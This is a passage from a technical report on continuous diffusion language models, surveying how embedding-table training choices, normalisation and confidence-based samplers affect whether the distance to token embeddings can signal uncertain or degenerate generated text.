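Squared error is easiest to minimize when all the embeddings are at a single point. Jiang and colleagues point out that if every token has the same embedding, any list of probabilities averages to exactly the right vector, so the reconstruction error is zero. Shrinking all the embeddings has a similar effect. In the three-token example, the 0.7/0.3 split between "tea" and "coffee" has an expected squared error of 0.168. If training made every embedding ten times shorter and the model gave each token a probability of one third, the expected error would fall by about 95%, to 0.009 (own arithmetic), even though the predictions would no longer indicate which token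 was right.

*Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids this by training its models with cross-entropy, as CDCD does. It doesn't train a regressor for the clean embedding, because both the target and the estimate would depend on learned parameters. With cross-entropy, identical embeddings are a bad solution because the network has to distinguish between tokens.

Cross-entropy creates the opposite problem. The noise has a fixed size, so longer embeddings are easier to tell apart. With two orthogonal embeddings of length 1 and noise of 0.5 in each coordinate, a noisy embedding is nearer to the wrong one 7.9% of the time. Doubling both lengths reduces this to 0.2% (own arithmetic). Dieleman and colleagues describe the result as uncontrollable growth of the embedding parameters. *Diffusion Language Models Generation Can Be Halted Early* (2023), which reproduced CDCD, gives the same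 explanation.

Squared error can also reward long embeddings. Li and colleagues point out that if the noisiest training level still contains some signal, very long embeddings make almost every denoising step easy. The sampler then can't generate a correct starting point, because that point would have to contain part of the answer. Their loss needs an extra term to prevent this unless the schedule ends in pure noise.

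If every embedding doubles in length, an output split evenly between two candidate tokens lies twice as far from each of their embeddings, while the distance due to leftover noise stays the same. A monitor tuned before the growth would then raise more alarms for the same degree of uncertainty.

### Normalising the embeddings

CDCD's solution is to divide each embedding by its length before using it. The stored parameters can still vary freely, but the network and the sampler receive only unit vectors. Dieleman and colleagues found this very effective, and it let them train the whole model with cross-entropy alone. According to *Continuous diffusion language models*, LangFlow and two other models from spring 2026 also use learned, normalised embeddings with cross-entropy.

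The growth continues out of sight, however. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) shows why. Stretching a stored embedding e doesn't change its normalised version, so the loss has no slope in that direction and the gradient g is perpendicular to e. For a plain gradient step of size η, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖e − ηg‖² = ‖e‖² + η²‖g‖²,

so the stored vector gets longer at every step. Its direction also changes more and more slowly, which works like a falling learning rate for the table. The paper's experiments suggest that this slowdown is beneficial.

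A monitor therefore has to use the normalised rows. Suppose the stored row for "tea" has grown to (3, 0). The network still uses (1, 0), which is 0.27 away from the generated vector (0.88, 0.24), but a monitor that used the stored row would calculate a distance of 2.13 (own arithmetic).

Giving embeddings equal lengths doesn't guarantee that they are well spread, because the loss also affects their spacing. Davis and colleagues trained a simple flow on unit-length embeddings with cross-entropy, and it underperformed. Cross-entropy alone pushes the embeddings apart, as described earlier, until noise confuses tokens about as often as it confuses one-hot vectors, which don't encode similarity between words. Plaid, the 2023 model, also has a squared-error term that pulls the embeddings together. That term alone would shrink them all to zero, but in Plaid the two forces balance.

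The balance can still leave tokens crowded. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the embeddings collapsed during training to about five effective dimensions, meaning that five directions accounted for more than 90% of their variance. The paper hypothesizes that crowding makes tokens easier to confuse when the sampler takes few steps or computes with low precision. One of its models, Sigma, includes a penalty that spreads the embeddings evenly over the unit sphere.

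In five dimensions, the tokens of a large vocabulary lie close together. If 50,000 tokens were placed at random on the unit sphere, the average distance from a token to its nearest neighbour would be about 0.09 in five dimensions and about 1.3 in 768 (own arithmetic). An error of 0.1 could easily change the token in five dimensions but would be harmless in 768.

### Difformer's measurements

In *Empowering Diffusion Models on the Embedding Space for Text Generation*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured collapse directly. Their model, Difformer, translates and summarises text. They computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings, which is near 1 when every embedding points the same way and near 0 when they are well spread.

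Diffusion-LM already had some protection against collapse, because its loss includes a rounding term that asks the decoder to identify each token from its embedding. Gao and colleagues found that this term fell almost to zero early in training. The embedding is nearly noiseless at that point, so identifying the token is too easy to put much pressure on the table. Their replacement, the anchor loss, asks the decoder to identify the token from the denoiser's prediction:

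L_anchor = −log p(true tokens | predicted clean vectors).

The predictions contain errors, so the embeddings have to be far enough apart for the decoder to recover the right tokens anyway.

The table gives their results for German-to-English translation. BLEU measures overlap with human reference translations, and higher scores are better. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the typical distance between two embeddings if all of them had length 1.

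| Training objective | Average cosine | BLEU | Typical spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Squared error and rounding loss | 0.32 | 27.89 | 1.17 |
| Squared error and anchor loss | 0.03 | 34.48 | 1.39 |
| The same, with frozen embeddings from another translation model | 0.02 | 30.14 | 1.40 |

The first row shows that comparing distances between models can be misleading. With a spacing of 0.14, the average of two typical tokens lies within about 0.07 of both, so the model with the worst translations would probably have had some of the smallest nearest-token distances. The last row shows that spread isn't sufficient either, since the frozen embeddings were just as well spread but lowered BLEU by more than four points.

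The BLEU scores in the second and third rows match those in a separate ablation for models trained with stronger noise, another of Difformer's changes. Without the stronger noise, the model scored 16.96 with the rounding loss and 22.70 with the anchor loss. The anchor loss therefore added about six points with or without the stronger noise, and the stronger noise added even more.

The stronger noise is meant to prevent a shortcut that matters for a monitor. When the noise is weak, a denoiser can do well in training by moving each vector to the nearest embedding and ignoring both the source sentence and the neighbouring words. Gao and colleagues prove that this shortcut becomes an optimal solution with a probability approaching 1 as the noise goes to zero and the number of dimensions grows. To test whether real models used it, they replaced the partly noisy text with pure noise but labelled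 it with a lower noise level. A model that used the source sentence could still have translated it, but the BLEU scores were low for nearly half the range of noise levels.

They then measured how often the nearest embedding alone recovers the right token, averaged over all noise levels. For Li and colleagues' noise schedule, the rate was 77%. Multiplying the noise by four reduced the rate to 15% and raised BLEU from 22.70 to 34.48. Multiplying it by seven reduced the rate to 5%, but BLEU fell to 33.88.

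A denoiser that takes this shortcut produces vectors close to token embeddings whether or not those tokens suit the sentence. Without the stronger noise, Difformer's intermediate predictions improved for the first third of sampling and then got worse. Gao and colleagues don't report the distances, but they probably kept shrinking while the translations got worse. In some of their examples, late steps damaged correct words, so their sampler skips the last five of its 20 steps.

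### Longer embeddings for rarer words

Embedding norms can also differ within a table. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that observed that rarer words tend to have longer embeddings, and credits Gao and colleagues with showing that this hurts performance. The evidence seems to come from an early version of Difformer. *A Survey of Diffusion Models in Natural Language Processing* (2023) lists imbalanced embedding scales among the problems Difformer tackled, with layer normalisation as the solution, whereas the 2024 revision of Difformer focuses on the anchor loss and the noise. The 2025 study rescales every embedding after each training step to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so all embeddings have length √d.

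Without such a correction, a distance monitor would be biased against rare words. Suppose that all token embeddings are orthogonal, with length 2 for rare tokens and length 1 for common ones. The midpoint between two common tokens is then 0.71 from each, and the midpoint between two rare tokens is 1.41 from each (own arithmetic). A threshold of 1 would flag only the rare pair, even though both midpoints represent the same uncertainty. Names and technical terms would probably trigger a disproportionate share of the alarms.

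### Vectors that are off the table but readable

The remedies so far have tried to bring vectors and embeddings together. In *Discrete Modeling via Boundary Conditional Diffusion Processes*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that an exact match is the wrong goal, because the decoder maps a whole region of vectors to each token and requiring one point in that region is impractical. Ordinary diffusion training ignores the region's shape, so it can treat a vector inside the region and one outside it as equally likely.

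Their method finds where the path from a token's embedding to a given noise vector leaves the region that decodes to that token. Suppose "tea" is at (1, 0), the noise vector is (−0.5, 1.0), and the decoder picks the token with the largest dot product. "Tea" scores 0.4 higher than "coffee" at the clean vector, and "coffee" scores 1.0 higher than "tea" at the noise vector. If s is the share of noise in a mixture of the two vectors, the mixture reaches the boundary when 0.4(1 − s) = 1.0s, which gives s = 0.29. The boundary vector is (0.57, 0.29), and it lies 0.52 from both tokens. Every mixture with less noise still decodes to "tea" (own arithmetic).

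Gu and colleagues then rescale the noising path so that it starts at or near this boundary instead of at the embedding. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how close the starting point is to the boundary, with 0 giving ordinary diffusion. They report improvements of up to 7.8% over earlier diffusion models on translation and summarisation. Their argument suggests that a monitor should measure a vector's distance to the edge of its region, as a margin does, rather than its distance from the embedding.

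Shen and colleagues went further with CoDAR by giving the decoder access to the whole sequence. They ran the comparison described earlier, between a linear classifier and a Transformer, at 64 dimensions as well as 768.

| Dimensions | Linear classifier, one position | Transformer, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15.4% | 84.1% |
| 768 | 29.7% | 91.5% |

The additional dimensions nearly doubled the linear classifier's score but still left it 62 points behind. Shen and colleagues explain the gap with an identity about expected log loss. If X_i is the vector at position i, Y_i is its token and H is entropy, or remaining uncertainty, the best position-by-position decoder is worse than the best whole-sequence decoder by

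Σ H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y | X).

Part of this gap arises because the vectors at other positions contain information about a token. The rest comes from dependence between the tokens themselves. For example, a vector might be equally close to "tea" and "coffee" while the next vector clearly decodes to "beans". A decoder that takes both vectors as input can output "coffee", although the first vector hasn't moved any closer to it.

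CoDAR's vectors come from a frozen, pretrained text embedding model that processes the whole sequence, so they are contextual and were never rows of a token table. The 29.7% therefore doesn't show that nearest-embedding rounding fails on seven tokens out of ten in general. In a per-token design, a clean vector is easy to decode on its own, which is why Difformer's rounding loss fell almost to zero. The Transformer also conditions on the tokens it has already recovered and can predict some of the others from general patterns in language, so its score doesn't measure only what the vectors contain.

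The result does show that a vector that is unreadable on its own can be readable in context. Shen and colleagues also add small amounts of Gaussian noise to the vectors when they train CoDAR's decoder, so that it tolerates the generator's errors. The better this training works, the less a small displacement indicates about the final token.

### Freezing the table

A developer could freeze the embedding table before training starts, but this can make the model perform worse. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) compares several embedding tables in otherwise similar models trained on web text for 250,000 steps. Perplexity here measures how well the model itself predicts held-out text, and lower is better.

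| Embeddings | Dimensions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 25.9 |
| Random, frozen | 16 | 46.5 |
| Learned | 768 | 28.4 |
| Random, frozen | 768 | 69.8 |
| From the language model BERT, frozen | 768 | 52.7 |
| From BERT, equal lengths, frozen | 768 | 50.2 |
| From BERT, equal lengths, then learned | 768 | 28.7 |
| One-hot, frozen | vocabulary size | 64.9 |

Equalising the lengths of BERT's embeddings improved perplexity by 2.5 points, and training the embeddings improved it by another 21.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from adapting the embeddings to the diffusion model.

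Jiang and colleagues avoid most of that drawback by freezing late. They start from LangFlow checkpoints, whose embeddings have already adapted to diffusion, freeze the embedding table with every row at length √d, and then train only the denoiser. Their loss compares the predicted probabilities directly with the true token, because a squared error between vectors can't distinguish predictions that average to the same vector. With equal training budgets, this version reached the lowest generative perplexity on both datasets, at 34.87 and 80.08. It beat continued training with vector squared error, with cross-entropy, and with the same new loss but a trainable table.

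Their split between unavoidable error and the network's own fitting error also explains why a falling rounding error is hard to interpret when the embeddings can change. Changing the embeddings affects both parts, and the effects can offset each other. If the average rounding error falls between two checkpoints, the denoiser may have improved, or the embeddings may have become easier to land near.

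With the embedding table fixed, Jiang and colleagues could describe how the final states relate to it. They tracked the distances along the sampling path and checked at the end whether two ways of decoding agreed. The wide gap described earlier between the nearest and second-nearest tokens shows that the sampler had settled on particular tokens, but not that those tokens were correct. A sampler can settle just as firmly on a wrong word, and both ways of decoding can agree on it.

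### Decoding by direction

In *One-Step Text Generation by Seq-Drifting*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discard the length of the generated vector. Their model produces a whole sequence in one pass, without gradual denoising. Training moves each output towards tokens that are plausible in its context. To discourage repetition, it also moves each output away from those at other positions and in other samples.

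Vector length causes a problem when training pushes outputs away from each other. The model decodes by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Two vectors that both point at "tea", with lengths 1 and 5, lie 4 apart but produce the same word. If training rewarded distance alone, the model could increase it by lengthening its output vectors, without making the outputs more varied. Liu and colleagues therefore scale every output and every embedding to length 1, and remove the part of each training push that would only change the length. The model reached a generative perplexity of 36.01 on a standard news dataset in a single step.

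After this scaling, the distance between a vector and a token embedding is √(2 − 2 cos θ), which depends only on the angle θ between them. A monitor could still use this distance, but it could no longer detect the norm drift described earlier, because scaling makes vectors at (1.8, 0) and (1, 0) identical. Liu and colleagues also designed the attraction to favour the nearest plausible token over an average of several, so training partly aims for small distances. They caution that closeness between embeddings does not guarantee that a token fits the surrounding text.

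Scaling to length 1 also changes the distances for models that do produce averages. The average of ten orthogonal unit embeddings lies 0.95 from each of them before scaling and 1.17 after. For a hundred embeddings, the distances are 0.995 and 1.34 (own arithmetic). The scaled distance separates the two cases better because it includes information that was previously in the norm. The CDCD paper reports that a similar rescaling of the posterior mean during sampling worked less well, so it may be better to scale a copy of the vector for the monitor and leave the sampler unchanged.

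### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

These training choices change the typical distance by large factors. The table shows the nearest-token distance for an even split between two tokens under four of the designs above. The values were calculated for this report and assume 768 dimensions and orthogonal embeddings unless otherwise noted.

| Embedding table | Distance for a 50/50 split |
|---|---|
| Length 1, as in CDCD | 0.71 |
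| Length 0.1·√d, mentioned earlier | 1.96 |
| Length √d, as used by Jiang and colleagues | 19.6 |
| Length 1 with an average cosine of 0.99, like Difformer's collapsed table | 0.07 |

A threshold of 1 would flag the second and third cases and pass the first and fourth, although the model's uncertainty is the same in all four. Dividing each distance by half the typical spacing between tokens would fix this particular problem, because all four distances would become 1.

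The same distance to the nearest token embedding can mean different things in different models, depending partly on how the denoiser learned to use the embedding table. A model trained with weak noise may move a vector to the nearest embedding regardless of context. If the sampler clamps vectors to token embeddings, the distance after clamping is always zero. A decoder that uses context may not need the vector to be near any embedding. Distances can also change between checkpoints of the same model if the embedding table is still being trained. A usable threshold would have to come from known good output of the same checkpoint, with the same sampler settings and the distance measured at the same point in sampling.

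## Sampling experiments that treat rounding error as confidence

Several samplers measure uncertainty during generation and use it to adjust the rest of the run. If the uncertainty measure identifies positions that are likely to be wrong, redoing or postponing them should improve the output. This tests the low-confidence claim only indirectly, because a sampler can improve for other reasons, and better output doesn't show how many good tokens were also flagged.

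### Posterior Refinement

The clearest case is Posterior Refinement, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in June 2026. Its sampler works in rounds, using a one-hot flow model that can produce a complete draft in a single run. Training leaves some positions clean and adds noise to the rest, so the model learns to complete a text around any set of fixed tokens.

1. Leave the prompt and any accepted tokens clean, and fill every other position with fresh Gaussian noise.
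2. Run the network to get a draft, which consists of a list of token probabilities for each position.
3. Accept the top token wherever its probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.999 in the main experiments. If too few positions qualify, accept the most confident ones until the round has its minimum number.
4. Go back to step 1 with the positions that remain, and stop when the budget of network runs is used up.

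Once the sampler accepts a token, that token never changes. The sampler compares top probabilities and doesn't compute a distance, but as shown earlier, for one-hot vectors a threshold on the top probability is equivalent to a threshold on the distance.

The main novelty of Posterior Refinement is that it computes confidence from a complete draft, so a token's probability can reflect how well it fits the rest. Masked diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in, usually accept the tokens with the highest confidence first, but they compute that confidence while other positions are still blank.

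Agarwal and colleagues tested this on unconditional Sudoku, where the model starts from an empty grid and any valid board counts as correct. The table gives the percentage of valid boards for different numbers of network evaluations.

| Method | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, standard sampling | 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 33.8 |
| Masked diffusion, most confident first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.2 |
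| The flow model, with confidence computed before drafting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |
| The flow model with Posterior Refinement | 22.2 | 87.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

With 81 evaluations, one per cell, ordering by confidence works well for every model. With fewer, the model has to fill several cells at once, and only Posterior Refinement produces many valid boards. The third row uses the same kind of network as the fourth, so the flow model alone doesn't explain the difference. But unlike the fourth, the third row picks each digit independently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the better confidence signal and how much from more coherent drafts.

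### Model error and randomness in the data

Confidence before drafting fails here because it can be the same for good and bad outputs. Suppose the training data consist of "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers. Before any text exists, the model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. If it picks both words at once, half of its outputs will be "New Angeles" or "Los York", with the same probabilities as the correct names.

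A flow map turns each noise vector directly into one complete text. A perfect flow map would send half of the noise vectors to "New York" and half to "Los Angeles", with a top probability of 1 at both positions. A real network will probably blur the border between the two halves. Near that border, it might give "New" a probability of only 0.6, which would raise the rounding error.

Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern in a toy problem with two possible outcomes. The one-step flow map's top probability was high for most inputs and low near the border, where the outcome was ambiguous. The confidence computed before drafting was the same for all inputs. They conclude that this earlier confidence mixes randomness in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) with the model's own uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty). They hypothesize that the flow map's imperfections expose the epistemic uncertainty.

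If they are right, a perfect flow map would always end exactly on a token embedding, so any remaining distance must come from the network's own error. A posterior mean, by contrast, can be far from every token embedding without any error. The end of a flow map is therefore a better place for a monitor, at least in principle.

### How well the signal finds errors

Posterior Refinement does well on tasks with checkable answers, given how few evaluations it uses. It solved 71.2% of hard Sudoku puzzles with four evaluations, up from 4.1% with one. The best competing method, a discrete diffusion model called Duo, solved 58.4% with 128. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the models answer by writing a short Python program, Posterior Refinement got 19.0% right with 32 evaluations, compared with 18.0% for masked diffusion with 1,024. An autoregressive model with the same kind of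 architecture did far better, at 63.3%.

For a monitor, the more relevant observation is that the wrong digits in Sudoku drafts were consistently among the low-confidence ones. Agarwal and colleagues don't report an AUROC or a false-alarm rate for this. Suppose a draft has 50 new digits, 10 of them wrong, and the sampler rejects 40, including all 10 wrong ones. The observation would hold, but the sampler would also have rejected 30 of the 40 correct digits. A refinement loop can tolerate this because it only has to regenerate the rejected digits, but the monitor would be much less useful to a person who had to check 40 flagged digits to find 10 errors.

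The threshold experiments give some idea of how small a wrong token's rounding error can be. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at two thresholds.

| Evaluations | Hard Sudoku, 0.99 | Hard Sudoku, 0.999 | GSM8K, 0.99 | GSM8K, 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 51.9 | 71.2 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 54.6 | 78.1 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 56.3 | 81.4 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
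| 32 | – | – | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| 64 | – | – | 15.0 | 19.1 |

The looser threshold helps when the budget is very small, because the sampler has to accept tokens quickly. With a larger budget, it lowers the Sudoku score by 25 percentage points. One wrong digit ruins a board and the sampler can't undo it, so some wrong digits probably had top probabilities between 0.99 and 0.999. Their vectors would have been within a Euclidean distance of about 0.014 from a corner of the simplex, where corners are 1.41 apart (own arithmetic). A monitor with a seemingly strict cut-off, such as 0.1, would have missed them.

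The threshold has to be this strict because small error rates accumulate. If 50 tokens each had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 50 would be right only 61% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per token, a 50-token text would be entirely right 95% of the time, but a 1,024-token text only 36% of the time (own arithmetic).

Other ablations on GSM8K, all with 32 evaluations, suggest that a token's absolute confidence matters as well as its rank. Accepting a scheduled number of top-ranked tokens per round gave 7.8% accuracy, using only the threshold gave 12.8%, and combining them gave 19.0%. Reusing the original noise for rejected positions lowered accuracy to 14.4%, since the same noise can lead the network back to the tokens it has just rejected. None of the ablations accepts the same number of tokens at random, which would be the most direct way to isolate the signal's value.

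The evidence for ordinary prose is weaker. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 lowered generative perplexity from 9.71 to 7.40 at 32 evaluations. Entropy stayed at about 3.8 to 3.9, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from repetition. But nobody labelled individual tokens as good or bad, and the published samples still contain errors. In one sample from a model trained on web text, the nonsense word "meofus" appears in an early draft and remains after the sampler has accepted most of the 1,024 tokens. One example isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The models are also small, with 29 million parameters for Sudoku and about 170 million for web text.

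In this system, top probability carries the same information as rounding error, so none of these results shows that a distance adds information beyond top probability. Testing that would require a model with learned embeddings, or at least a comparison with the Euclidean distance.

### Ranking positions by entropy

*Token Time Continuous Diffusion for Language Modeling* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2026) provides the random control that the Posterior Refinement experiments lack. Its sampler removes noise from each position at its own rate. It first runs the network once with pure noise at every empty position and computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities at each one. Positions with low entropy get a high rank and become clean early, so they can guide the predictions at other positions. The ranks stay fixed for the rest of the run.

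The signal comes from probabilities. The distance from the noisy vectors to the token embeddings couldn't replace it at this stage, because those vectors are pure noise. The distance from the network's averaged prediction to the token embeddings could, but Bansal and Sanghavi don't use it.

The experiment tested the sampler on Sudoku puzzles with about 25 of the 81 cells filled in, using one-hot vectors and a six-million-parameter network. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

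| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, same noise level everywhere | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| Continuous, random ranks | 1.0 | 22.3 | 36.8 | 37.9 |
| Continuous, ranks from entropy | 31.5 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 0.6 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Masked diffusion, lowest entropy first | 11.7 | 68.3 | 92.9 | 97.3 |

The second and third rows differ only in how the sampler assigns the ranks, so comparing them isolates the effect of the confidence signal. At 16 steps, using entropy adds about 31 percentage points, which is good evidence that a model's uncertainty identifies the harder cells in a puzzle with one solution. Agarwal and colleagues agree that using confidence before drafting works in this setting and fails when many answers are valid.

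Masked diffusion overtakes the continuous sampler at four steps and stays ahead. This may be because it recalculates the entropies after each step, whereas the continuous sampler uses a ranking made before it generates anything.

With this design, a monitor that measured the noisy vectors partway through a run would give misleading results. At the halfway point, a position ranked at the 10th percentile still has a noise share of 0.80, while one at the 90th percentile has 0.20. The first would lie about four times as far from its scaled token embedding (own arithmetic). The distance would therefore largely reflect the ranking from the start of the run and would not be independent evidence that the token had turned out badly.

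In *Inverse-Confidence Sampling for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (ICML 2026), Rekesh, Rector-Brooks and Liu use confidence in the opposite direction, giving more of each step's denoising to the tokens with lower confidence. They call this counter-intuitive, but explain that it lets informative parts of the text emerge early and anchor the rest. The method substantially improved sample quality on two text datasets and on images of handwritten digits, without retraining the models. The abstract mentions only per-token confidence, which could be computed from either probabilities or distances.

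Bansal and Sanghavi finish the confident tokens first, while Rekesh and colleagues prioritize the uncertain ones, and both report better output. The tasks and models differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an uncertain token isn't necessarily a bad one. It may be an informative word, such as a name or the subject of a sentence, that many continuations depend on. A monitor that flagged every uncertain position would probably flag many of these words.

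### Confidence during training

*Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* applies a confidence signal during training instead of sampling. Many continuous models use self-conditioning, which means that the network receives an earlier estimate of the clean vectors as an additional input. The paper multiplies each estimated vector by

w = 1 − H / log V,

where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities and V is the vocabulary size. The weight is 1 if the network is certain and 0 if every token is equally likely. Adding this weight lowered generative perplexity from 74.03 to 61.73 after 50,000 training steps, the largest improvement from any of the paper's six changes.

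With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, ordinary ambiguity lowers the weight only a little. An even split between two tokens gets a weight of 0.94, and an even split between ten gets 0.81 (own arithmetic). The benefit might therefore come largely from weakening very vague estimates, or from weakening the extra input in general. The paper lists controls that would settle this, including a constant weight and weights shuffled between tokens, but reports no results for them.

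The paper also constructs two predictions with the same entropy but different scatter among the embeddings. As with the synonyms discussed earlier, distance depends on which tokens share the probability, so showing that an entropy signal works doesn't by itself show that a distance signal does.

Any of these signals can be low even when the text is poor. *DiLaDiff* (2026) reports that a small masked diffusion model got stuck repeating high-confidence tokens, such as "the" and full stops, when it accepted its most confident tokens first. The same rule gave reasonable text in a model also guided by a continuous summary, although entropy fell from about 5.40 to 5.00. According to the paper, confidence is a reliable guide in larger discrete models. Masked models generate no vector to measure, but a continuous model that was equally confident in its repeated tokens would have a small nearest-token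 distance at each of them.

### Distance without probabilities

Unlike the systems described so far, Naparstek's Projected Autoregression never outputs a full list of token probabilities, so any measure of uncertainty has to come from the positions of its vectors. The sampler keeps a tail of up to 16 unfinished vectors. At each step it moves every vector in the tail part of the way towards the network's latest prediction, converts the oldest one to a token, and adds a new random vector at the end.

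Naparstek interprets distance as uncertainty, but the sampler doesn't use distance. A vector's position in the tail determines both how far it moves and when it becomes a token, so a vector that is still far from every token embedding gets no extra time.

To study what happens in the tail, Naparstek compared each vector with the centre of the group of token embeddings closest to it. With a tail of 16, the vector's cosine similarity to that centre rose by 0.181 from the first to the last refinement step, and a measure of spread fell by 0.088. With a tail of two, the similarity rose by 0.080 and the spread fell by 0.037. The shrinking cloud of plausible tokens mentioned earlier is based on these measurements. The paper defines spread as the cosine distance to the same centre, but that would make the two changes equal and opposite, which they aren't. The spread measure was probably something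 else, such as the distances within the group.

Either way, the probes describe an average trend. They don't show whether vectors with a wider set of candidates turned into worse tokens, which is what a monitor would need.

The generation results also don't depend much on the narrowing. Naparstek adapted a three-billion-parameter language model and compared it with a standard autoregressive version on 50 prompts. The adapted model scored 0.001 for repeated four-token sequences with a tail of 16, but it already scored 0.002 with a tail of one, where the vector becomes a token immediately. The standard version scored 0.480 when it always took the most likely token, and 0.000 with a repetition penalty. Its MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human text, was also higher, at 0.953 against 0.849 for the adapted model. Naparstek acknowledges that the adapted model's answers were less relevant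 to the prompts.

One of the paper's tests comes close to linking large distances with bad text. Naparstek varied how far the vectors move at each step, and the slowest setting produced short, incoherent output. Over 16 steps, this setting would leave about 40% of the random starting vector in place, compared with less than 0.01% for the default setting (own arithmetic). Because the starting vectors are short, the finished ones would probably also be short and therefore far from every token embedding. The incoherent text also had the highest share of distinct words of any setting, 0.986, so a diversity score would have rated it best. The test used only ten prompts and did not measure the distances, and it provides little evidence on whether distance would find the bad tokens in a run with normal settings.

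### Vector length as confidence in translation

The idea of reading confidence from a generated vector is older than the current diffusion models. *Von Mises-Fisher Loss for Training Sequence to Sequence Models with Continuous Outputs* (Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2018) describes translation models that output a 300-dimensional vector at each step and look up a nearby word embedding. The embeddings came from existing word models and were scaled to length 1.

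Their loss treats the output vector ê as a description of a probability distribution over directions. Its direction is the centre of the distribution and its length is the concentration, which measures how tightly the distribution clusters around the centre:

p(e | ê) = C(‖ê‖) · exp(ê · e),

where e is a word embedding and C is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A length of zero means that every direction is equally likely, and as the length grows, the distribution approaches a single point. In this design, a long vector is supposed to mean that the model is confident, so the norm drift described earlier would count as information. The plain distance from ê to a unit-length embedding would be misleading, because it would grow with the model's confidence.

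In practice, training made the vectors longer without bringing their direction much closer to the right word. Kumar and Tsvetkov added two penalties to counteract this. In 300 dimensions, if the right embedding typically has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the output, the original loss is lowest at a vector length of about 665. With both penalties, it is lowest at about 18. For a cosine of 0.5, the lengths are about 200 and 9 (own arithmetic, with a standard approximation). A higher cosine still gives a longer vector, so length could still rank outputs by confidence, but it can no longer be read as the concentration.

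The best version of this model scored 32.1 BLEU from French to English, slightly above the 31.4 of the strongest conventional baseline that also picked one word at a time. A version trained with the new loss scored 29.5, while an otherwise comparable one trained with squared error scored only 27.2. Based on manual analysis, the paper attributes the lower score to hubness, in which a few words are the nearest neighbours of many different output vectors. If a hub is closer to the output vector than the correct word is, the monitor measures the distance to the hub and may record a smaller value for the wrong word than it would have for the right one.

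Kumar and Tsvetkov also briefly tried using the loss to choose between candidate translations. The loss combines the vector's length with its similarity to the chosen word, so it is close to the kind of score a monitor would use. Their initial experiments showed no significant gains, though they don't give figures, and beam search has other difficulties besides the score. This is still one of the few cases in which researchers have used such a geometric measure to try to pick better text.

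### Stopping when the vectors settle

A sampler can also use confidence to decide when to stop. *Diffusion Language Models Generation Can Be Halted Early* tested this on three older models: a reproduction of CDCD called DDLM, the one-hot model SSD, and Plaid. It compared three adaptive rules, which stop the run when the entropy of the predicted probabilities falls below a threshold, when the predictions hardly change between steps, or when the tokens stay the same for several steps. None of these rules uses distance to the embedding table.

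In DDLM, the signals agreed well. In 200-step runs, the tokens stopped changing after about 100 steps. By then, the entropy was close to zero and the predicted vectors had reached a length of 16, the length of every embedding in the model. For a weighted average m of embeddings with length 16, the distance to the nearest one lies between 16 − ‖m‖ and √(256 − ‖m‖²). If m has a length of 15.9, that distance is between 0.1 and 1.8, while two orthogonal embeddings are 22.6 apart (own arithmetic). A distance rule would therefore probably have stopped DDLM at about the same point as the entropy rule.

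Early halting saved about 40% of the steps for DDLM and 10–15% for SSD without reducing measured quality. For Plaid, the entropy fell steadily throughout the run and the other signals stayed constant. The adaptive rules therefore had no advantage over stopping after a fixed number of steps, which saved 10%. A threshold that marks a finished text in one model may be useless in another, even when both predict token probabilities.

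These rules detect that the text has stopped changing, not whether it is good. The paper also varied the amount of starting noise in DDLM. With no starting noise, the output had a much better average loss per token under a separate language model (0.44, compared with 3.72 at the normal noise level), but its share of distinct words was 0.00. Five identical copies of a varied text would score close to 0.2, so the model must have been repeating almost nothing but a single token. With less starting noise, the noisy vectors also passed through their shortest length sooner, so the runs with more repetitive text were further along at an early stage.

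## Experiments that deliberately break the generator

Breaking a generator on purpose, as removing DDLM's starting noise did, helps test the claim about degenerate text because the cause of the failure is known. In normal output, a correlation between margin and quality can have many causes. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* reports experiments that deliberately damage ELF in several ways.

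Du and Ma measure most of this damage by the gap in decoder score between the chosen token and the runner-up, not by the distance to the nearest token embedding. When this gap, or margin, is m, the native decoder gives its chosen token e^m times the probability of the runner-up. They usually summarise the margins by their 10th percentile, which about nine in ten positions exceed.

### Compressing the vectors

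ELF's vectors have 512 dimensions. Du and Ma used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the vectors for real text vary most. They kept only each vector's components along the top directions, then converted the result back to 512 dimensions. The denoiser and decoder still received vectors of the right size, but without the information in the other directions.

The decoder still makes most of its original choices when the vectors are compressed to 128 directions, which keep only 64.8% of the variance. This compression moves the vectors by about 59% of their typical distance from the average vector (own arithmetic), so even a large displacement can be harmless. With 64 directions, agreement with the original choices is 93.8% and the 10th-percentile margin is 1.90.

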